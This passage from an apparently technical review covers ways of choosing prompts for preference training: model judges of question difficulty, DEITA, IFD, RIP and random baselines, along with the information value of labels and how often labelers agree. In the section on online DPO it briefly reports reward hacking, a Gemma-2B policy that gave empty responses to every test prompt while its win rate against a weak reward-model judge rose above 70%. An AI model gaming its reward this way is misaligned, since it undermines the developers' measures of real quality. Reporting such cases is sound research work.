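Comparisons did better in eleven of the twelve cases. Xiong and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Raina and Gales of 658 reading questions, in which ChatGPT-3.5 reached 0.40 with comparisons and 0.18 with ratings. Comparisons may do better because they need no fixed scale. A judge can identify which of two questions requires a rarer fact even if it can't interpret the 70th percentile for physician assistants.

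The six judges picked the harder question in only 53% to 65% of individual comparisons, though Gemma 4 exceeded 80% when the questions were furthest apart in difficulty. Most judges reached about 95% of their final correlation with measured difficulty after 10 to 15 comparisons per question, so further comparisons added little. Gemma 3's correlation on PANCE stayed near 0.06 however many comparisons it made.

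Comparisons also take more model calls. Each one covers two questions but requires two calls, one for each order, so ten comparisons per question come to ten calls per question instead of one. Measuring difficulty directly takes ten sampled responses per prompt. A verdict can be much shorter than a response, so comparing should still take less compute, but the saving is smaller than the number of labels saved might suggest. For a large pool, a developer could compare a few thousand prompts and train a small scorer on the results, as with Evol Complexity but with comparisons that link different topics.

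### Answering instead of judging

Another way to estimate a question's difficulty is to have models answer it. The same medical study gave the questions to 13 open-weight models and recorded how much probability each one put on the correct option. The best model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.33 with difficulty on USMLE and 0.39 on PANCE, somewhat below the correlations from Gemma 4's comparisons. Recording only whether a model was right gave a correlation of at most 0.27, since one right or wrong answer shows little about how close the model came.

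Adding signals from answers to the comparisons and a few basic features, such as question length, raised the correlation on held-out questions from 0.425 to 0.447 on USMLE and from 0.450 to 0.480 on PANCE. Both gains were within sampling error.

Having models answer the questions, instead of estimating difficulty directly, helped much more on the NAEP questions. Acquaye and colleagues had models play classes of up to 300 students at four skill levels, from "below basic" to "advanced", and counted how many answered each question correctly. Direct estimates of the success rate had been almost useless, but correlations for the simulated classes ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 among the main models. Averaging the three best models gave correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for grades 4, 8 and 12. These three figures are somewhat optimistic because the team used the same questions to choose the best models.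 Averaging all ten models gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.74.

Models that were worse at mathematics often, but not always, simulated students better. Gemma 2 9B answered 72% of the questions correctly on its own and reached correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, while Qwen2.5 32B answered 93% correctly and reached 0.51 to 0.62. Llama 3 8B was worse than Qwen at both, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.44. The simulated students' most common wrong answer matched that of real students on only 31% to 47% of questions, compared with the 20% to 25% expected by chance.

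A developer choosing preference data has less need for simulated students, because the policy can answer the prompts itself. Grading those answers directly measures the difficulty that a simulation would only estimate.

### Difficulty for people and for models

The exam studies measure difficulty for people, which need not match difficulty for a language model. The fact that Wilson disease rules out a copper IUD is obscure to many medical students but may be easy for a model trained on the medical literature. Sun and colleagues point out that human labels mostly reflect what is hard for people, not for current language models.

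Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, measured difficulty for models instead, using the results of thousands of language models on three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), six logic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, and WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning). They showed two frontier models ten questions with known difficulty, then asked them to predict the difficulty of the rest. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model. The table gives R², which is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

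| Predictor | GSM8K | Logic tasks | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Trained RoBERTa | 0.36 | 0.65 | −0.04 |

Frontier judges therefore also have trouble predicting which prompts are hard for models. R² falls when predictions are on the wrong scale, even if their order is right, so the judges may rank prompts better than these numbers suggest. Even so, a small model trained on measured difficulty did far better than the judges on the logic tasks. Wang and colleagues found a smaller advantage on the admissions test, where the best of the trained encoders reached a rank correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1.

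Measured difficulty can also be wrong. About 1% of the GSM8K test questions had an error in the reference answer, and these questions looked much harder than the rest because models lost credit for correct answers. A reward model that undervalues good responses to a chat prompt would also make that prompt look harder than it is.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether rewriting questions makes them harder, an assumption behind Evol Complexity. They had a language model edit questions to add a feature linked to difficulty, such as a fourth quantity to keep track of. Average accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on GSM8K and 24 on the logic tasks. However, 29% of the GSM8K edits and 22% of the logic edits did not make the question harder. Evol Complexity uses more general instructions and doesn't check the results against measured difficulty, so its failure rate could well be higher.

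### Why strong judges underrate difficulty

Capable models often treat a question as easy because they find it easy. On the admissions test, GPT-5 at its default reasoning effort called 57% of the truly hard questions easy and labeled no questions hard, so a developer couldn't have used its "hard" label to find hard questions. GPT-5.4 recognized fewer than 5% of the hard questions. GPT-5's labels still had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true levels, because it called hard questions "medium" more often than it did easy ones.

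Telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student raised its correlation with measured difficulty from 0.38 to 0.50 in a separate test, but the same instruction slightly lowered GPT-4.1's. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied more than 20 models in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* and found that high performance often made difficulty estimates worse, because the models struggled to simulate a less capable student. The models also failed to predict their own limitations, so asking the policy to rate how hard prompts are for itself isn't an obvious solution.

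Researchers can at least tell a judge which model or person to estimate difficulty for. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 in separate runs how hard each task was for a typical language model and for a college graduate. But a "typical" model may differ greatly from the policy in training. This problem is likely to grow with the gap between judge and policy, which is wide when a frontier judge chooses data for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

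Judges also underrate difficulty for reasons other than high ability. Tabib and Deedar (2025) found in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* that GPT-4o, which was far from the strongest judge in these studies, favored the easier categories when it labeled 1,825 programming problems. It chose the right one of three difficulty labels only 37.75% of the time, while a conventional classifier trained on explicit features of the problems reached 86%.

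### Why GPT-4o did so well on chat prompts

UltraFeedback contains many kinds of prompts, so a judge can get much of the difficulty ranking right by recognizing the kind of task. Exam questions are more alike. Medical exam writers, for example, follow guidelines that discourage padding and needlessly complex wording, which removes many surface cues to difficulty. A judge may therefore do well across a mixed prompt pool but poorly among the math prompts within it, as one predictor of mean reward did.

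The measure of difficulty for chat prompts is also less independent than the one for exam questions. An exam question's difficulty is measured by having people or models answer it and checking their answers against a key. For a prompt such as "Suggest a name for my bakery", a reward model scores the answers instead. If GPT-4o and the reward model both treat unusual prompts as difficult, they will agree whether or not the policy does badly on them. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the reward model can affect their measure and cite the GPT-4o check in support of it, but that check can't rule out biases the two models share.

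This is harder to judge for open-ended answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared reward models and language-model judges with human ratings, and concludes that both need to make finer distinctions among equally good responses to open-ended questions. Having people grade the policy's responses to a few hundred UltraFeedback prompts would better test both GPT-4o and mean reward.

### What applies to preference prompts

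The findings about how judges use a scale probably carry over to preference prompts, because bunched scores and sensitivity to wording appeared across subjects and models, and neither depends on having an answer key. Comparisons probably also keep their advantage over ratings when the prompts have clear standards of success. This is less certain for pairs such as a request for a bakery name and a request for a poem, where "harder" may not have a definite meaning.

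The correlations are only suggestive. The near-zero result on NAEP concerns children's mistakes in mathematics, and a judge that can't predict those may still identify prompts that are too hard for an 8-billion-parameter policy. The results from Cui and colleagues are more relevant because they concern model difficulty, but they come from short questions with checkable answers. The 85% agreement on UltraFeedback comes from real preference prompts, but it shows only that one judge agreed with one reward model.

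A developer can test a judge on their own pool by sampling ten responses to each of 200 random prompts and comparing the judge's ranking of the prompts with their mean rewards, both overall and within each kind of task. That takes 2,000 responses, far fewer than scoring a large pool by sampling would need. A sample this size is enough to tell a useful judge from a useless one, but not to choose between two similar ones. With 201 USMLE questions, for example, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.425 ran from 0.30 to 0.53.

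## From instruction tuning to preference data

Most of these scorers come from instruction tuning, where researchers used them to find the examples most worth training on. Their results there were weaker than one might expect, which is useful to know before asking whether they also work on preference data.

### The DEITA experiment

The most direct comparison of the early scorers dates from 2023. Liu and colleagues used each score to choose 6,000 examples from each of two pools, trained LLaMA-1 13B on each selection, and tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, which grades answers from 1 to 10. The stronger pool had 300,000 examples from WizardLM, UltraChat and ShareGPT, three datasets used to train leading open models of the time. The weaker pool had 100,000 examples from Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN, which Liu and colleagues considered lower in quality and more repetitive.

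| Selection method | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest prompts | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest perplexity of the response | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Most InsTag tags | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| Direct rating, 50,000 candidates | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| Semantic tree nodes, 50,000 candidates | 5.65 | 4.82 |
| Evol Complexity, 50,000 candidates | 5.73 | 5.29 |
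| Evol Complexity, full pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |

Evol Complexity did best of the complexity scores on both pools. Perplexity did worst, and Liu and colleagues found that high-perplexity examples typically had very short responses. IFD roughly tied with random selection on the stronger pool but scored only half as high on the weaker one. The weaker pool includes FLAN, a collection of conventional language tasks, many with brief answers, so IFD may have picked a lot of examples like the one-word answer to "Can I freeze bread?"

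Direct rating and node counting covered only 50,000 examples from each pool, so the fair comparison is with Evol Complexity on the same samples. Evol Complexity beat both methods on those samples, but on the stronger pool it did slightly worse than random selection. It beat random selection on that pool only when it picked the top 2% of 300,000 examples instead of the top 12% of 50,000. Either only the very top of the ranking is useful, or differences of this size are partly luck.

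These gains could plausibly be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report a score for random selection in two tables, and for the weaker pool the scores are 4.93 and 4.34. They don't explain the difference. If it comes from drawing different random examples, a second draw moved the score by 0.59, almost as much as Evol Complexity's lead of 0.64 over random selection on that pool. InsTag's lead of 0.05 is far too small to be meaningful. Choosing the longest responses, which requires no scoring model, did slightly better on the weaker pool than Evol Complexity.

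For the final DEITA models, Liu and colleagues multiplied each example's complexity score by a quality score for its response and skipped near-duplicates. With 6,000 examples from the stronger pool, this raised the MT-Bench score to 6.46. They also report that a model trained on 3,000 examples chosen this way did about as well as one trained on all 300,000.

DEITA did not use any of these scores to choose preference data. One DEITA model, based on Mistral 7B, was also trained with DPO on 10,000 pairs drawn at random from the UltraFeedback pairs used to train Zephyr, another open model. DPO raised the model's score from 7.22 to 7.55 on MT-Bench and from 80.8% to 90.1% on AlpacaEval. Zephyr, which trained on 60,000 pairs, scored 7.34 and 90.6%. Random selection worked well here, but the result doesn't show whether choosing pairs by complexity would have worked better.

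### Larger pools and random selection

Later studies tested some of the same scores on pools closer in size to the ones developers use today. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, chose 10,000 examples from each of two pools: OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million mostly model-written examples, and the 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. They repeated random selection five times. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. Cross-entropy here is the total loss over an example's tokens, so unlike perplexity it favors long responses.

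| Pool and model | Five random selections | Highest IFD | Highest cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 57.0 to 59.3 | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 51.6 to 54.0 | 48.7 | 47.6 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 58.5 to 59.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 52.8 to 54.4 | 53.1 | 54.1 |

IFD did worse than all five random selections in three of the four cases. None of the six methods that Xia and colleagues tested was significantly better than random selection, and the lowest p-value was 0.30. Their test compared only a handful of benchmark scores, so it could easily have missed a small gain. The random selections differed from each other by up to 2.4 points, so a study with only one random baseline can find a gain or loss of that size by chance.

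Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used still larger pools in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They trained Llama 2 7B on examples chosen from a pool of 5.8 million and from a random subset of 200,000, then averaged the results of seven tests. They trained a separate model for each test when choosing 10,000 examples, but one model for all seven when choosing 326,000. "Balanced" random selection draws equally from each source dataset, which prevents the largest ones from dominating.

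| Selection method | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million | AlpacaEval only (326,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 | 33.9 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 | 5.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 | 20.7 |
| Highest IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 57.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 45.6 |

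On average, IFD and high perplexity both did worse than random selection. Selecting the same number of examples from a larger pool made them worse still, probably because a larger pool contains more of the unusual examples that get extreme scores. IFD did very well on AlpacaEval, the one test of general chat, but its average was low mainly because of tests such as SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage. IFD scored 17.0 on SQuAD, while balanced random selection scored 87.9. SQuAD answers come straight from the passage, and copying lowers IFD, so selecting by IFD may have removed the examples that teach this skill. Ivison and colleagues attribute the AlpacaEval result to IFD's bias toward particular data sources, because training on GPT-written data raises AlpacaEval scores.

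The best-performing method, RDS+, picks the training examples whose hidden states are most similar to those of a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions that represent the target tasks. It doesn't measure difficulty. When the sample questions came from Arena-Hard, the model scored 59.4 on AlpacaEval, slightly above IFD, and still averaged 50.4 over the seven tests.

Neither study included InsTag or Evol Complexity. Mirza and colleagues did test DEITA's method, selecting 100,000 examples from 707,000 and training five models on each selection. Their own pipeline combines difficulty with response quality and controls the mix of tasks. It had the highest average score over 13 benchmarks, ahead of DEITA, random selection and training on the whole pool. But it only tied with random selection on MT-Bench, where the choice of data made surprisingly little difference. They suspect this is because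 every selection contained GPT-4 responses, which strongly influence MT-Bench scores. When they repeated the experiment on a pool dominated by two kinds of task, no method clearly beat random selection.

Even the ranking of the scorers varies between studies. In 2026 Han and Huang selected 10% of two instruction-tuning datasets with each method and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the resulting models with models trained on all the data. Their score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1 means a tie. Across two models and two datasets, IFD scored between 1.19 and 1.29 and DEITA between 1.08 and 1.14. Liu and colleagues had found the reverse on both of their pools, at least for complexity alone. Han and Huang's main comparison has no random baseline, so we can't tell from it whether either method beats random selection. They expect their own method to carry over to DPO but leave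 the test to future work.

### The same scorers on preference data

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether these scorers also work on preference data. They took 20,000 WildChat prompts and generated 64 responses to each with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scored the responses with ArmoRM, a reward model, and for each prompt used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Then they trained the same Llama model with DPO, once on all the pairs and once on each filtered subset.

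Their own method, RIP (short for Rejecting Instruction Preferences), filters prompts by looking at the pairs they produced. It rests on two hypotheses: that poor prompts lead to poor responses, and that they lead to responses of widely varying quality. The version that did best keeps a prompt only if it meets three conditions:

- The rejected response's reward is above the median for all rejected responses.
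- The rejected response is longer than the median.
- The reward gap is below the median.

RIP therefore prefers prompts where even the policy's worst response is fairly good, which is nearly the opposite of selecting for measured difficulty. The first condition compares reward levels across prompts, so it also depends on the arbitrary constants in reward models.

In the table, "AlpacaEval 2 LC" is the length-controlled win rate. Yu and colleagues computed IFD and perplexity on the chosen response. The last filter before RIP keeps pairs whose two responses share many words.

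| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 LC | AlpacaEval 2 raw | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 20.9 | 21.8 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Usefulness judge, yes or no | 4,299 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Usefulness judge, 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| InsTag, at least two tags | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
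| InsTag, variety of tags | 9,952 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| IFD | 9,902 | 47.6 | 37.6 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| Perplexity | 14,851 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 40.8 | 43.4 |
| Word overlap between responses | 9,904 | 49.0 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

The results for the older scorers depend on the benchmark. All six filters that ignore the rejected response lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score. But on Arena-Hard, only IFD lowered the score, from 37.9 to 32.2, while both usefulness judges, perplexity and the two InsTag filters raised it. The usefulness judges also appear helpful on the third benchmark.

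Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. Yu and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for Arena-Hard, which extend about two points in each direction. Only four filters have intervals that don't overlap with the unfiltered model's. The yes-or-no judge, word overlap and RIP did better, and IFD did worse. RIP has a big advantage on AlpacaEval 2, but its Arena-Hard interval overlaps with the yes-or-no judge's, so on that benchmark RIP may be no better than the less elaborate method of asking a large model whether each prompt is useful.

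The WildBench results are harder to interpret, because every filter raised the score, including filters that keep quite different prompts. Removing almost any part of WildChat may help, or the single unfiltered run may have scored low by chance. Yu and colleagues also kept all 20,000 prompts and changed only the pairs, by rejecting a response from the bottom quarter of the ranking instead of the worst one. This raised WildBench to 44.5 and Arena-Hard to 40.7, about as much as most of the prompt filters did, and left the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score almost unchanged at 48.2.

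In instruction tuning, IFD did best on chat. Ivison and colleagues found that it raised the AlpacaEval score well above that of balanced random selection. With preference data, however, it lowered the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 45.9% to 37.6%. Part of that drop comes from length, since the model's answers became about 22% shorter and the length-controlled win rate fell by only 0.8 points. The Arena-Hard scores here are not corrected for length, so shorter answers may explain some of the loss there too. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the perplexity filter also shortened answers relative to no filter but still raised the Arena-Hard score.

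### Results with human labels

The labels in the WildChat experiment came from a reward model. Yu and colleagues also used HelpSteer2, in which people rated two responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. The responses came from ten models rather than from the policy.

| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 LC | AlpacaEval 2 raw | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,161 | 25.2 | 23.1 | 26.8 | 37.1 |
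| Usefulness judge, 0 to 5 | 5,376 | 27.8 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 37.2 |
| RIP | 5,081 | 34.6 | 32.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |

The prompt judge lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score on WildChat but raised it here, so prompt judges do not always lower it. The judge's gain on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error, and its gain on WildBench is negligible.

RIP improved every score, but on HelpSteer2 the best version used only one of its three conditions, the length of the rejected response. It used the human ratings only to identify the rejected response, not to filter prompts. In tests of one condition at a time, filtering by the ratings helped less than filtering by length. The result is good evidence that some prompts are better left out of a human-labeled dataset, but it doesn't confirm the full RIP method.

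### Problems with the comparison

Liu and colleagues tested DEITA by comparing 6,000 selected examples with 6,000 random ones, whereas Yu and colleagues tested RIP by comparing subsets of 4,299 to 15,963 prompts with all 20,000. A filter in the RIP experiment therefore had to make up for the data it removed. Yu and colleagues found that performance on their validation set improved as they added unfiltered prompts, up to about 20,000, and then leveled off. A filter that halves the set thus starts at a small disadvantage, which makes the gains on Arena-Hard more impressive and the losses on AlpacaEval 2 less damning.

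The filters also kept a much larger share of the data than Liu and colleagues, who selected the top 2% of a pool. The RIP comparison does not include Evol Complexity, the complexity score that did best for Liu and colleagues.

The validation results help with both problems because they include a random subset and several cutoffs for each score. Yu and colleagues used them to choose the settings in the main table. The figures are average ArmoRM rewards on 470 prompts.

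| Prompts used for DPO | Validation reward |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 0.1830 |
| Random 10,000 | 0.1820 |
| 10,000 with at least two tags | 0.1826 |
| 10,000 with at least three tags | 0.1812 |
| 10,000 with at least five tags | 0.1818 |
| Top 75% by perplexity | 0.1833 |
| Top 50% by perplexity | 0.1827 |
| Top 25% by perplexity | 0.1797 |
| All but the lowest quarter by IFD | 0.1835 |
| All but the highest quarter by IFD | 0.1832 |
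| RIP | 0.1898 |

Stricter cutoffs didn't help, although they should have if these scores found the prompts most worth labeling, at least until the subset became too small. Prompts with at least five tags did no better than random ones, and the quarter with the highest perplexity did worst. Its small size can't be the whole explanation, because RIP did far better with fewer prompts. With IFD, removing the supposedly hardest quarter worked about as well as removing the easiest. This is the clearest evidence that the older difficulty scores didn't carry over to preference data, although it comes from one pool and from the same reward model that labeled the pairs.

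Tuning may have favored RIP. Yu and colleagues chose among four or five cutoffs for tags and IFD, but RIP has three conditions with several possible cutoffs each, so there were more chances to find a combination that happened to do well on the validation set. The final benchmarks limit this problem because they use different prompts and judges. As a further check, the cutoffs tuned for the 8-billion-parameter model also worked on Llama 3.3 70B without retuning. RIP kept 17,725 of 40,000 prompts for that model and raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 54.3% to 67.7% and its Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9.

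RIP's advantage depends on which model scores the responses. When ArmoRM scored them, RIP raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.4 points and the Arena-Hard score by 5.2. When Llama 3.1 405B scored them, the gains were 4.2 and 1.4 points.

The description of the IFD filter also contains a mistake or an omission. Yu and colleagues say the best setting dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of prompts, which should leave about 15,000, but the main table lists 9,902. It isn't clear which filter produced the low Arena-Hard score.

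RIP is also less useful for saving on labels than its results suggest. It runs after labeling because it depends on which response is worse and by how much. Choosing 4,538 prompts also took 1.28 million responses, at 64 per prompt, although RIP still helped with eight per prompt. A developer could filter with a reward model first and then buy human labels only for the remaining prompts, but Yu and colleagues did not test that.

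### Why a score might not carry over

Instruction tuning learns from one good answer. For a prompt x with target response a, the loss is:

Loss = −log π(a|x)

Instruction tuning trains the model on every token of a target answer, which usually came from a person or a stronger model. A difficult prompt can be valuable because it comes with a demonstration of how to answer it.

Preference training learns from the difference between a chosen response c and a rejected response r to the same prompt x. The DPO gradient is proportional to the gradient of log π(c|x) − log π(r|x), so if both responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel.

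Suppose a prompt asks for forty references to be put into one citation style. In instruction tuning, a perfect list from a stronger model trains the policy on all forty entries. If the policy instead writes two lists for a preference pair, and they are identical until one omits the thirtieth entry, the first 29 entries contribute nothing to the DPO gradient. If the two lists are identical throughout, the whole pair contributes nothing, however complex the prompt is. The prompt's complexity score is the same in all three cases.

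The source of the response matters too. In the WildChat experiment, the chosen response came from the policy itself rather than an outside reference, so IFD and perplexity were weak measures of what the policy couldn't do.

Yu and colleagues conclude that filters which look only at the prompt or the chosen response don't generalize well to preference pairs. Their results support this, since only word overlap and RIP improved all four benchmark scores, and both use the rejected response. But the difference between the two responses accounts for little of RIP's success. Using only its two conditions on the rejected response, without the limit on the reward gap, gave a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of 57.1%, compared with 57.8% for the full method. Avoiding prompts with short or low-scoring rejected responses helped most, and the theory about differences between responses doesn't predict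 that by itself.

Another possible explanation is the starting model. Liu and colleagues started with a model that had only learned to continue text, while Yu and colleagues started with one already trained to follow instructions. Complex prompts might be less useful to the second model even in instruction tuning. Separating these explanations would require using the same model, prompts and subset sizes for both kinds of training, which none of these studies did.

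### Uncertainty and random selection in online DPO

The older scorers might fail on preference data because they don't measure the policy's uncertainty. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a method that does, Muldrew and colleagues' combination of entropy and implicit reward gap. The experiments used online DPO, in which the policy generates new responses as it trains, so the scores stay up to date.

The researchers trained four small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Several judges supplied the labels. The table shows the results with judges from the GPT-5 family, the strongest of these judges. The win rate is against the same policy before DPO, so 50% means no improvement. Each figure is an average over three runs.

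| Prompts | Judge | Policy | Random selection | Uncertainty-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

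Random selection beat uncertainty-based selection in all six comparisons. With GPT-5 as the judge, the policy trained on uncertainty-based selections was no better than before DPO. In the other 21 comparisons, which used smaller reward models as judges, random selection had the higher win rate 11 times and uncertainty-based selection 10 times.

Those 21 results deserve less weight because the model that labeled the training pairs also judged the win rate, and a policy can learn to exploit a weak judge. In one run with a reward model called Beaver, Gemma-2B ended up giving empty responses to all 16 test prompts while its win rate rose above 70%. The study therefore also measured accuracy on standard benchmarks.

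On that measure, uncertainty-based selection sometimes prevented a large drop. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness prompts with Beaver, average accuracy fell by 9.6 points with random selection and barely changed with uncertainty-based selection. The paper suggests the method may make training more stable for fragile models. Its UltraFeedback results are less encouraging. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under uncertainty-based selection and gained 1.1 under random selection. With Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost more than 9 points under both methods. These averages vary widely between runs, so three runs per setting are too few to establish which method is safer.

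The selection method also lengthened each cycle of labeling and training from 9 seconds to 181. That is hard to justify with AI labels. If human labels cost a dollar or more each, three minutes of computing per batch would be a small added cost, worth paying if the policy learned more from the selected pairs, but these experiments give little sign that it does.

The paper proposes that a modern model's own responses already provide enough useful contrasts, so a random sample works well. But it tested only one selection method, which chooses prompts and pairs together. Random selection may have done better because high-entropy prompts are poor choices, or because pairs with large implicit gaps are. Testing entropy-based prompt selection with random pairs could separate these explanations.

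## Whether hard prompts are the right ones to label

A difficulty scorer ranks prompts, but the developer still has to decide which part of the ranking to label. In most training experiments that compare hard and easy data, the easy data gives better results. However, "hard" refers to how badly the policy does on a prompt in some experiments, and to how close the two responses in a pair are in others.

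### The case for hard prompts

A policy has little left to learn from prompts it already handles well. It makes most of its mistakes on harder prompts, so labeling those can correct more. DPO's weighting seems to support this, since a pair has almost no effect on training once the policy strongly favors the chosen response.

A human judgment costs at least a hundred times as much as one from an AI model, so buying human labels for prompts that an AI judge can handle looks wasteful. A policy that never trains on hard prompts may also get worse at them, as one model did at mathematics in an experiment described below.

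The argument for labeling hard prompts assumes that a hard prompt yields two responses of different quality and that the labeler can tell which is better. Neither is guaranteed. For example, the Phaistos Disc is undeciphered, so if a prompt asks for a translation, both responses may be invented, and the labeler would have no sound basis for preferring one.

### How much a label tells the developer

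Information theory can put a number on this. Suppose the developer believes before labeling that response A is better with probability p, perhaps because a reward model predicts it. The labeler picks the better response with probability a. The label then carries this much information, in bits:

I = H( p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − a) ) − H(a)

H(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

The first term measures how unpredictable the label is. The second subtracts the part caused by the labeler's errors. A perfect label on a 50/50 question carries 1 bit of information.

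If a pair is evenly matched and the labeler is right 60% of the time, the labeler is equally likely to pick either response, so the first term is 1. Subtracting H(0.6), which is 0.971, leaves 0.029 bits. If the developer is already 80% sure which response is better and the labeler is right 95% of the time, the labeler picks the developer's favorite with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. H(0.77) is 0.778 and H(0.95) is 0.286, which leaves 0.49 bits. The second label gives about 17 times as much information as the first, even though the developer knew more beforehand.

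| Developer's belief before labeling | Labeler is right | Information in the label |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 50/50 | 77% | 0.22 bits |
| 80/20 | 95% | 0.49 bits |
| 50/50 | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 99/1 | 95% | 0.04 bits |

Labels on very easy pairs are nearly worthless too, as the last row shows. A label is most valuable when the developer can't predict it but the labeler can judge the pair reliably. So uncertainty in the developer's model is a good reason to buy a label only if the two responses really differ.

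Collecting more labels on a close pair is an expensive way to reduce labeling errors. If labelers are right 60% of the time and make independent errors, it takes about 65 of them for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

The calculation measures what a label reveals about which response is better, not how much the policy improves. It also assumes that one response is better, which may not be true when the responses are two pleasant bakery names.

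### How often labelers disagree

We can check whether 60% accuracy is realistic by looking at how often labelers agree. Two labelers who are each right with probability a, and who err independently, agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². At 60% accuracy that is 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Measured agreement between labelers is higher than the 60% example implies. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives agreement of about 65% on the most challenging comparisons in an earlier summarization project, where both summaries came from the same policy. That implies an accuracy of about 77%, so a label on an even pair would carry 0.22 bits instead of 0.03. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites agreement of about 73% between screened labelers on instruction-following data, which implies an accuracy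 of about 84%. The 60% example is therefore pessimistic, although a label on a close pair still looks worth less than half as much as one on the clearer 80/20 pair. These conversions may also overstate accuracy, because two people who both favor the longer response will agree even when it is the worse one.

Many disagreements between annotators are about whether either response is better. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house experts and people hired from the general public compared the same 209 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a tie and the other preferred one of the responses.

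Agreement is also low on requests from real users. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.27 for the MultiPref dataset and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People are not very consistent with themselves either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares individual people's scores on pairs of similar prompts in PRISM, a dataset of human preference scores. The median person's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs. Some of those differences may be legitimate, since the prompts were not identical.

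All of these figures describe responses or pairs, and there is much less evidence on how disagreement varies with prompt difficulty. *The Impact of Preference Agreement* argues that agreement depends heavily on the difference in quality between the two responses. A 2019 study of biomedical text, *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, found a correlation of only about 0.3 between its difficulty score for a sentence and agreement among the workers who labeled it. A developer therefore can't assume that labels on hard prompts are noisy, and even the Phaistos Disc prompt can yield a pair that is easy to rank.

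### Training on the hardest prompts

To test prompt difficulty directly, Xiao and colleagues ranked the UltraFeedback prompts by the policy's mean reward. They trained one model with DPO on the hardest quarter and three others on equal numbers of prompts drawn at random from the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average of three |
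|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
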